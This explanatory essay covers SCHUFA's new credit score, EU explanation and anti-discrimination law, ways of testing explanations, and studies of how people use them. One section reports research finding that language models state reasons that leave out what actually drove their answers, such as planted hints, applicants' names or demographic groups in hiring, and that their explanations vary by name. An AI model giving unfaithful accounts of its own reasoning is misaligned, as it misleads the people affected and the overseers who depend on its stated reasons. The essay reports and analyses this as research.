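In June 2026 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) analysed complaints that advice centres had received about the new score between March and May. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes particularly striking cases, so it can't show how common such problems are. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of 695. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary features of his age, such as a short credit history, as risks.

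The published criteria partly explain both scores. None of the twelve measures savings, and several give better scores to people who have had the same address, card or bank for a long time. But knowing the criteria doesn't settle whether this is fair. Another consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties, but this is only a correlation.

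Other consumers complained that their rating had fallen although their finances hadn't changed. They can't use the new table to find out why, because it doesn't show how SCHUFA calculated the old score. According to SCHUFA figures that Huertas cites, 83% of consumers stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If these percentages apply to all 68 million people in SCHUFA's files, more than five million moved down.

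Correcting the data can be difficult too. When one man wanted to correct the age of his address, which can be worth up to 94 points, SCHUFA asked him for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a separate position paper by the federation vzbv, calls for credit agencies to inform people whenever a company reports a default. A new entry can do a lot of damage before the person knows about it.

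Even if a consumer calculates her new score correctly, her bank may not have used it. At first, only about 25% of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's older industry scores used the new one. SCHUFA expected that share to rise to about 50% by the end of 2026, and companies may keep using the old scores until the end of 2028.

dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* accused SCHUFA of a new lack of transparency in September 2026, and that SCHUFA denied it. The dispute concerns additional credit data that companies can request. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls the additional scores "invisible", and IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that they undermine SCHUFA's promise of transparency.

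Huertas suggests that the published score's twelve criteria may not distinguish finely enough between borrowers, so a bank may need other data or its own model. In that case, the readable score would be only one input to a decision that the consumer still can't follow. Even a bank that uses only this score has a minimum, which SCHUFA's table doesn't show.

German law has become stricter since the complaints. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). vzbv expects the new scoring rules in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to strengthen consumers' rights, but asks whether they will reliably cover every external credit score.

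The Federal Court of Justice's October rulings against SCHUFA concerned its old score. According to taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026), consumers should receive information about that score if it puts a contract at risk. SCHUFA is replacing the score, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated and sees them as setting a dangerous course.

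### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model gives its reasons in words, so it can seem easier to understand than any scorecard. Suppose an employer gives a model an applicant's CV and asks whether to interview her. The model recommends rejection and adds that she lacks leadership experience.

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text so far. Any detail in the CV can influence the recommendation, including the applicant's name or a two-year career gap. If the recruiter then asks for a reason, the model produces more text that fits the CV, the question and the recommendation. This process doesn't guarantee that the new text names the details that influenced the recommendation.

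The employer can ask the model to reason in writing before it makes a recommendation. The recommendation can then depend on that reasoning, but it can still depend directly on the name or the gap.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, summarises two studies that identified this problem several years ago. Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotyped characteristic. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models.

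In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so more detailed reasoning is not necessarily more honest.

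This design is convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. But the hints were artificial, and both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did badly on Chen and colleagues' test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still leave out what influenced its answer.

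In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models on job applications. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

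### Different names, different justifications

Language models may also explain the same decision differently to different people. Veldanda tested this in May 2026 with five models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. The experiment used 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic characteristics, usually signalled by a name. The five models produced 400 pairs of explanations in total.

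Each prompt stated the outcome, such as a rejection, and asked the model to justify it. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite outcome in the same scenario. Because the models didn't make the decisions themselves, the experiment can't show whether their reasons matched a decision process. But it shows how readily a model will supply reasons for a decision someone else made.

Within a pair, the explanations differed in length by a mean of 30 words and a median of 13.5. Differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, including tone, reading level and expressions of uncertainty. This result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether the typical size was above zero. Almost any variation in wording would pass that test, including variation between two names from the same group. Comparing explanations for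 names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect when the group doesn't change.

The comparisons that take direction into account are more informative, but only four of the 25 were significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians and were harder to read. The religious comparison rests on only eight scenarios, and 25 tests at this threshold would produce about one significant result by chance. Explanations for racial minorities were two words shorter than those for White people, but this difference was not significant.

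The choice of model mattered more. The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 and under 13 for Llama. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

An employer that lets a model write its rejection letters should therefore compare letters for similar applicants. A fixed template would remove most differences in length and tone, but the stated reasons could still be false.

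### What an employer could truthfully say

If the recruiter simply follows the recommendation and forwards the model's reason, the letter will read, "We rejected you because you lack leadership experience." The employer doesn't know that this is true. An honest letter would be more awkward:

"A language model read your application and recommended against an interview. Our recruiter followed the recommendation without reading your CV. The model gave a lack of leadership experience as its reason, but we have not checked whether this affected the result."

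This letter describes the system's role, as Article 86 of the AI Act will require once it covers such systems. The letter probably doesn't give the main elements of the decision, because the employer hasn't found out what they were. If the process counts as solely automated, the GDPR already requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and an untested reason from the model is a poor basis for that account.

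The employer could find out more by changing the CV and running the model again. The employer should run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model rejects the original CV in 18 of 20 runs, a version with added leadership experience in 17, and a version without the career gap in only 4. The employer could then truthfully write that the gap strongly influenced the recommendation and that adding leadership experience made little difference.

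Such tests can miss factors that mattered. If the gap and the lack of leadership experience were each enough for a rejection, removing only one would not change the decision. A CV also contains far more details than a credit file, so the employer has to guess which ones to test.

It would be more reliable to use the model only to extract facts from the CV, such as four years of accounting experience and no experience of managing staff, and then rank applicants with a published points table. The employer could then show the applicant the facts and her points. If the model had missed the team of six she managed in her last job, she could point to the line in her CV and ask for a new score.

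A recruiter could also read the CV and decide independently, in which case the explanation should give the recruiter's own reasons. Seeing the model's recommendation first could influence that judgement, so it would be safer for the recruiter to write down a decision and the reasons before looking at the recommendation.

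## How the quality of an explanation is tested

Researchers test explanations in two ways. They can run the model again to check whether an explanation is accurate, but this doesn't show whether anyone can use it. They can also give explanations to people and measure what those people think, know or do afterwards. The results can be misleading, because people sometimes like an explanation that is false or uninformative.

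### Measuring the explanation itself

Tests that don't involve people usually measure one of three properties. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model did. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when irrelevant details change or somebody tries to manipulate it. Complexity is how much the explanation contains, such as the number of inputs it mentions.

A common test of faithfulness removes inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the result changes. In the model with three inputs, an applicant with long residence but no job or savings scored 30. Suppose each input is "removed" by replacing her answer with that of someone who has all three and scores 80. An explanation that ranks her lack of a job first does best, because the first replacement raises her score to 50. Starting with savings raises it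 only to 40, and starting with residence leaves it unchanged.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) also give formulas for the other two properties in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. For robustness, they change a case slightly and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. A high number is bad because the explanation changed a lot although the output hardly did. For complexity, they add up all contributions, ignoring minus signs, and divide the total by the square root of the sum of their squares. The applicant's contributions of −30, −20 and 0 give 50 ÷ 36.1, or about 1.4. An explanation with a single contribution scores 1, and one that spreads the result evenly over 60 inputs scores about 7.7.

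An explanation method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, and the one with the most concentrated explanations was also the least stable. A letter that always gives "insufficient creditworthiness" as the reason would be useless, even though it would be perfectly stable and very short.

### Why there is usually no answer key

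Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so the others can't simply be compared with it. Even for the three-input model, whose formula is public, which explanation does best in the removal test depends on the reference person. If that person has no job, no savings and no long residence, replacing the applicant's answers about a job and savings with that person's changes nothing, but replacing her answer about residence lowers her score from 30 to 20. The explanation that ranks residence first now does best.

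The eight versions of the Shapley value differ in the same way, because each defines a missing input differently. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore had to check their fast approximations of each version against a separate, slower and more exact calculation. A close match shows that a program computed the chosen definition correctly, but not that the definition was the right one.

Counterfactuals are easier to check, because each one describes a single run of the model.

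### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to turn such properties into a measure of legal suitability. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven criteria:

- for faithfulness, whether the explanation avoids naming irrelevant inputs, avoids missing relevant ones, and covers the model's full reasoning;
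- for robustness, whether it is stable and resists manipulation;
- for complexity, whether it is short and how much detail it gives.

ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the authors then revised every one using the research literature. The ratings are therefore expert opinions about methods in general, not measurements of particular explanations.

The legal part of the score comes from the authors' reading of the Act. For each duty, they decided which criteria the law makes mandatory (weight 1), preferable (0.75) or partly required (0.5), and ignored the rest. They divided each rating by 5, took a weighted average within each of the three properties, and averaged the properties that the duty requires. A method scores zero if it works at the wrong level or stage. For example, a method that only describes the whole model can't satisfy Article 86, which concerns a single decision.

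| Duty | Best methods (score out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Information for deployers and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that almost always gives the same result as the model. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract a set of rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows an input's average effect across many people.

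SHAP's 0.80 under Article 86 is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. The faithfulness score is too high, because SHAP received full marks for not missing relevant inputs even though it can give a relevant input a contribution of zero, as it did with the job in the three-input model. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, scores 0.67 by the same formula, tying with RuleSHAP for third place. The scores are therefore a poor reason to prefer a set of rules to counterfactuals, the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested in Dun & Bradstreet.

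The rankings depend heavily on how the law is read. Sovrano and colleagues treat brevity as mandatory under Article 86 and full coverage as unnecessary, but the article mentions neither and requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful". If brevity no longer counted, Anchors would fall from second place to seventh of the nine eligible methods, while SHAP would stay first. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but this test doesn't cover the larger uncertainty about whether the law requires a criterion at all. They also state that a high score does not prove compliance.

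### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

An explanation can pass a test of accuracy and still mislead the person who relies on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family brings them below the limit, applies again, and is refused because of the home.

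Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models for refusals under seven sets of rules on benefits and computer access. Because the rules were explicit, a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Some refusals had several reasons, and 17,859 explanations of these refusals fully stated at least one correct reason. In 37% of those explanations, changing the cited facts could not reverse the refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct detected these failures no better than chance. For the most capable models, changing the cited facts could reverse the refusal in 92% to 99% of such cases.

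The same problem affects people who contest a decision. Even if the family proved that the authority had overvalued its assets, it would still not get the housing. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether applicants would have understood the better explanations.

### Four outcomes in people

Experiments with people often use a single word, such as "quality" or "trust", for results that can move in opposite directions.

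| Outcome | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people like, trust or accept the explanation or the system |
| Understanding | Whether they can predict what the system will do, or use what they have learned |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
| Ability to contest | Whether they challenge faulty decisions about themselves, on grounds that could succeed, and accept correct ones |

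The third outcome matters most for people who use a system's advice, such as loan officers, and the fourth matters most for people the system assesses.

### Satisfied by an empty explanation

Psychologists have known for decades that an explanation doesn't need much content to please people. In 1978, Langer and colleagues found that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real ones did.

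Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also measured understanding. Their 189 American participants chose the age at which fictional people should start drawing a state pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, one group got an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to increase the monthly payments. A second group got an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. A third group got no explanation.

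In ten further cases without help, the group with informative explanations was wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. Only the difference between the informative and empty groups was statistically significant. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. A bank that only surveyed its customers might therefore never notice that its letters were uninformative.

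Two studies of hiring also measure acceptance more than understanding. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. A "meaningful explanation" made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system, about as much as the option of a human assessment from the start (12.9) and less than a human review after a rejection (15.6). Having a human decide after suggestions from the AI added 28.7 points. Participants saw only the words "meaningful explanation" in a table, not an actual explanation, so the result shows that people want explanations but not which kind would help them.

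In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers who received explanations of an experimental system's decisions rated the system much fairer than their past experience of applying for jobs. But a new prototype easily seems fairer than remembered rejections from real jobs, and a fairness rating doesn't show whether the job seekers could have spotted a wrong decision.

### Understanding without better judgement

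*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether understanding a model helps people notice its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same in each case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

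In an experiment on apartment prices, people who saw the formula with two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who saw a formula corrected this error less than those who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

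The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better when they had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model. Recruiters may also benefit from deciding before they see an AI system's recommendation.

More recent experiments show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, cases with a model's risk score and either an explanation based on one of the eight versions of the Shapley value or no explanation. In 3,735 reviews, none of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised the odds of a more confident answer, by about 50% to 60%. The usual measures didn't predict which explanations the analysts would find clear. The version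 with the most concentrated explanations was among those they rated confusing.

Explanations can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which participants were right at first and the AI was wrong. With a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of these cases, and people with experience in 36.9%. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where participants read a model's flawed reasoning, higher trust ratings correlated with lower error detection (−0.45). In two experiments on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that one type of explanation increased trust in the first, but none made trust more appropriate in either.

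Some studies find that explanations help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in lending in which some evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's assessment. These evaluators were better at detecting cases where the factors contradicted each other. People who overruled the algorithm mainly in such cases outperformed both the algorithm and people working alone. A contradiction gives an evaluator something specific to check, which a list of each factor's contribution often doesn't. But people may not ask for useful explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions.

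### Challenging a credit decision

The experiment closest to a refused loan applicant's situation comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine they had applied for credit. Each participant saw five applications with the algorithm's decisions, and earned money for accepting the correct decisions and challenging the faulty ones. Some faults came from wrong data, and others from the algorithm's rules, which might ignore a relevant fact about the applicant.

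The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations:

- all the data available to the algorithm;
- the factors that mattered most;
- a combination of the two;
- that combination plus the exact rule that decided the case.

People who were shown the available data as an explanation judged the decisions best on average. This explanation helped them challenge faulty rules but made them worse at spotting wrong data. People who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions, but judged them worse on average.

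Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. More information may make an error harder to find, as in the apartment experiments. Or a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. An applicant who reads "we refuse anyone with two missed payments" may confirm that she missed two and not ask why the bank ignored five years of punctual payments.

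The experiment has limits as a guide to the law. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four was better than none. A decision counted as faulty if it differed from what a simplified model of default predicted, which is not the same as being unlawful. Participants also picked their reasons from a prepared list, which may have given them ideas that a real applicant wouldn't have.

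### Which outcome the law implies

The law ties explanations to people's ability to challenge decisions, so that ability is the outcome that best fits the legal standard. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), some scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest.

Understanding helps people contest a decision, and the law also requires it separately, since the information must be intelligible. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, treats knowing how a model works and why it reached a decision as the precondition for contesting that decision. Appropriate reliance on a system is mainly a concern of human oversight under Article 14. Satisfaction isn't a legal requirement, and a good explanation may lower it by showing an applicant that the bank treated her wrongly.

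Contesting a decision requires evidence that this decision is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that LIME and counterfactuals rarely provide it. LIME might indicate, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks like a mistake, but it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, and her own refusal could still be right. They name three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards:

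- incorrect data about the applicant;
- evidence that the lender neglected and that would have changed the result;
- other models, equally well supported, that disagree about her.

This may underrate counterfactuals that include the recorded data, because an applicant can immediately spot a wrong income figure in them. She would need more information to find the third kind of evidence, because she cannot tell from one model's result what other models would have predicted.

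### An experiment on contesting

A test of the legal standard could build on the British experiment. Researchers would give each participant an invented loan applicant's papers, including payslips, bank statements and a credit history, followed by several refusals. Half of the refusals would be correct, and the rest would each contain a fault, such as a mistyped income, a repaid debt that the lender still counted, or a refusal at 585 points when the minimum was 580.

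Each participant would randomly receive refusal letters of one type, with no reasons, an empty reason, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual plus the data used and their sources. Another group could get an Explanation Card. Participants would decide whether to challenge each refusal and give their grounds in their own words. They would earn money for correct choices but pay a small fee for each challenge, to reflect the time a real complaint takes.

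The main score would be the share of faulty refusals that people challenge, minus the share of correct ones. Some invented results show why both shares matter:

| Letter | Faulty refusals challenged | Correct refusals challenged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Empty reason | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Counterfactual with data | 70% | 20% | 50 |

The empty reason would more than halve the number of complaints, but only by discouraging people, including those with a good case. A bank might still count that as a success. Researchers would need nearly 400 people for each letter to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faulty refusals that people challenge, if each person judged one faulty refusal.

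Researchers should score the grounds for a challenge separately. They could correct the fault that a participant named, run the model again, and count the challenge as successful only if the result changed. Some cases should contain two faults, each sufficient for a refusal, to show whether a letter leads people to stop looking after they find the first. Researchers could then ask about satisfaction and understanding, so that the four outcomes are measured separately.

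The researchers would also have to check the letters against the model before the experiment, because participants couldn't. Even if the letters were accurate, a participant who saw only one applicant's file couldn't tell whether the lender treats women or older people worse.

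## Why an explanation may not reveal discrimination

An explanation usually concerns one person, but discrimination can often be seen only by comparing how a lender treats different groups. A refusal letter can therefore be true, short and clear even though the rule it describes is unlawful.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU law, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Deducting 50 points from every woman's score would be an example. The lender doesn't have to mean any harm. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) contrasts this with the closest American concept, disparate treatment, which requires intent.

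A company can't justify direct discrimination, apart from a few narrow exceptions. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) cites the Test-Achats judgment, in which the CJEU ruled against using customers' sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. For a lender, avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. A rule is appropriate if it helps to avoid them, and necessary if no less harmful rule would work as well. Whether a rule passes this test depends on all the circumstances, so it is often hard to tell in advance whether a practice is lawful. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence,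 and algorithmic decision-making* adds that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, which makes it difficult to establish even a preliminary case.

The list of protected characteristics depends on the sector and is longest in employment. For loans, EU directives cover ethnic origin and sex, and national law may add others, such as age.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

A proxy is an input that is not a protected characteristic but is correlated with one. In a city where ethnic groups live in separate neighbourhoods, a postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. Deleting ethnic origin from a model's data therefore doesn't stop the model from treating ethnic groups differently. A company could also choose proxies to disguise discrimination. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* says that when a model relies on a proxy by accident, lawyers can usually classify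 the result as indirect discrimination.

Some proxies are so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using them counts as direct discrimination, which the company can't justify. For example, the CJEU treated a refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination. According to Weerts and colleagues, it would also be direct discrimination to use a credit model that favoured married applicants in a country where same-sex couples can't marry.

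There is disagreement about how close the link between a criterion and a protected characteristic must be for direct discrimination. British courts ask whether everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In their classic case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because only men were worse off under the policy, even though men over 65 also got in free.

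The CJEU has been less strict. It held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs can be direct discrimination, because some religions require such signs, even though the ban also affects people who wear them for political reasons. But it has held that someone's country of birth alone does not establish their ethnic origin.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases largely fit a "but for" question. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, whereas a merely statistical link makes discrimination indirect at most. They add that the proxy must have had a significant influence on the result. The "but for" question is harder to answer for models, because several inputs that are harmless on their own can together form a close proxy. For example, if a school admitted only boys until 1990, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a former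 pupil over 60 is almost certainly male.

An average measure of correlation can also miss a close proxy. Weerts and colleagues used American census data on 48,842 people to measure how much each input revealed about sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271, although nearly everyone recorded as "husband" was male and nearly everyone recorded as "wife" was female.

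The CJEU returned to the question on 18 December 2025. Danish law requires some areas to reduce their share of public family housing, partly because more than half of the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Tenants who faced losing their homes argued that this was ethnic discrimination. The court held that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and that documents from the drafting of the law can help to prove the link (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23*, 2025). It left the Danish judges to decide whether the tenants faced direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or neither. Its Advocate General had found direct discrimination, but the court did not fully adopt that opinion (EU Law Analysis, 2026).

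The judgment helps the tenants more than it would help someone whose postcode lowered her credit score. The Danish legislature wrote its criterion into the law and recorded its reasons. A model that learns to deduct points for a postcode leaves no record of reasons, and most postcodes contain people of several ethnic origins. Her claim would probably be one of indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

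An explanation can still help reveal direct discrimination. If a letter gives pregnancy or marital status as the reason for a refusal, the applicant can see the problem without knowing anything about other applicants.

### A lender that requires three years at an address

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than three years. A thousand people from each of two ethnic groups apply. In group A, 800 pass, compared with 500 in group B, perhaps because more people in group B rent on short leases. Group B's pass rate is 62.5% of group A's, and its members are 2.5 times as likely to be refused.

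All 700 refused applicants get the same letter: "We refused you because you have lived at your address for less than three years. With three years, you would have received the loan." The letter accurately gives the only reason and the exact rule. An applicant can use it to correct a wrong moving date, but she can't see from it that the lender refused half of her group and only a fifth of the other group.

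Better explanation methods wouldn't help. If the lender changed her ethnic group in its data and ran the rule again, it would still refuse her, because the rule doesn't use ethnic group. SHAP would give her ethnic group a contribution of zero.

Even if all 700 refused applicants compared their letters, they would learn only that 500 of them belong to group B and 200 to group A. That would look suspicious, but if 2,500 people from group B had applied instead of 1,000, the same 500 refusals would mean that the lender had refused a fifth of each group. To compare the refusal rates, the applicants would also need to know how many people in each group passed, which the refusal letters don't show.

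If a court finds the disadvantage large enough, the lender may reply that people who have recently moved default more often. SCHUFA says the same of its own address criterion. If the lender's data support this, the rule is probably appropriate. Whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives.

Suppose that the lender could instead refuse people who have missed a rent payment in the past two years, and that this rule predicts repayment equally well. Under either rule, 4% of approved applicants later default.

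| Rule | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's pass rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at the address | 800 | 500 | 0.625 |
| No missed rent payments | 780 | 720 | 0.923 |

The second rule removes most of the disadvantage without making the lender's loans riskier. The lender would make 200 more loans, of which about 192 would be repaid, so it would struggle to argue that the residence rule was necessary. It might answer that rent records are expensive to check or easy to forge, and a court would have to weigh that. Its case would be weaker if it waived the three-year rule for existing customers, because the CJEU asked in the Danish case whether the law pursued its aim consistently.

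The comparison of the two rules is evidence about the lender's choice of rule, so it would never appear in an explanation of how the lender applied that rule to one person. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs three kinds of evidence, and the lender controls most of it:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each group, including people who passed | That the rule puts one group at a disadvantage | The lender, though it may not know applicants' ethnic origin |
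| Comparators, meaning people in a similar position | That the lender made an exception for someone from the other group | The lender |
| Alternative rules, tested on repayment data | That the rule was not necessary | The lender or its software company |

The third kind can be incomplete even in the lender's own files, because the lender knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. It has no repayment records for the recent movers it refused. To compare the rules fairly, it would need loans from before the residence rule, data from other lenders, or a trial in which it lent to some recent movers. Courts can shift the burden of proof to the lender, but she first needs facts that suggest discrimination.

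### What research finds about explanations and fairness

Many researchers have nevertheless presented explanations as a way to make AI fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations help people report, reduce or better judge unfairness. It found that the claims were often vague, lacked a moral argument for the kind of fairness they assumed, or overstated what the methods could do.

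Deck and colleagues point out that a low contribution from a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for groups to get equal results. Treating it as proof of equal results is a common mistake. The residence rule shows that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either. Suppose the lender required three years' residence from group A but only one from group B, and 800 people from each passed. The pass rates would be equal, but ethnic origin would affect individual decisions, and an explanation could reveal this. A court might well call this policy direct discrimination, so equal results don't guarantee that a system is lawful.

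Explainability tools are often poorly suited to revealing discrimination. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021), Alikhademi and Drobina found that many prominent tools lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias. An explanation can also be designed to hide a biased criterion.

Newer research examines whether the explanations are fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and describe a model that gives two groups the same results for different reasons. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group and both get the loan, but the model penalises the first more heavily for debt and rewards the second more for income. A test that only counts approvals would not detect this difference.

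Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in all relevant respects should get the same explanations, equally often, whatever group they belong to. The lender with the residence rule meets this sensible requirement, because it sends the same letter to everyone with less than three years' residence. Popoola and Sheppard stress that fair explanations don't make a model fair. They also argue that explanations from post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, and cite evidence that such explanations tend to be worse for minorities. They say no existing measure captures whether all groups are equally able to understand and act on the explanations they receive.

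Experiments on whether people notice bias have had mixed results. Deck and colleagues report that some types of explanation have helped people recognise unfairness in some contexts. Starke and colleagues found that people rated a system as less fair when explanations helped them understand that its results were biased. But Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that ratings depended mainly on whether the result was favourable. Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could raise trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair.

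Most of these experiments measured only opinions about fairness. In the residence example, nobody could tell from the letter alone whether the rule was biased, because a lender whose rule affected both groups equally would send the same letter.

### What the AI Act requires

If an employee came up with the three-year rule and the software only applies it, the AI Act probably doesn't cover the software, because recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by humans. If a credit-scoring model learned from past loans to deduct points for recent moves, the Act's high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. Discrimination law applies in both cases.

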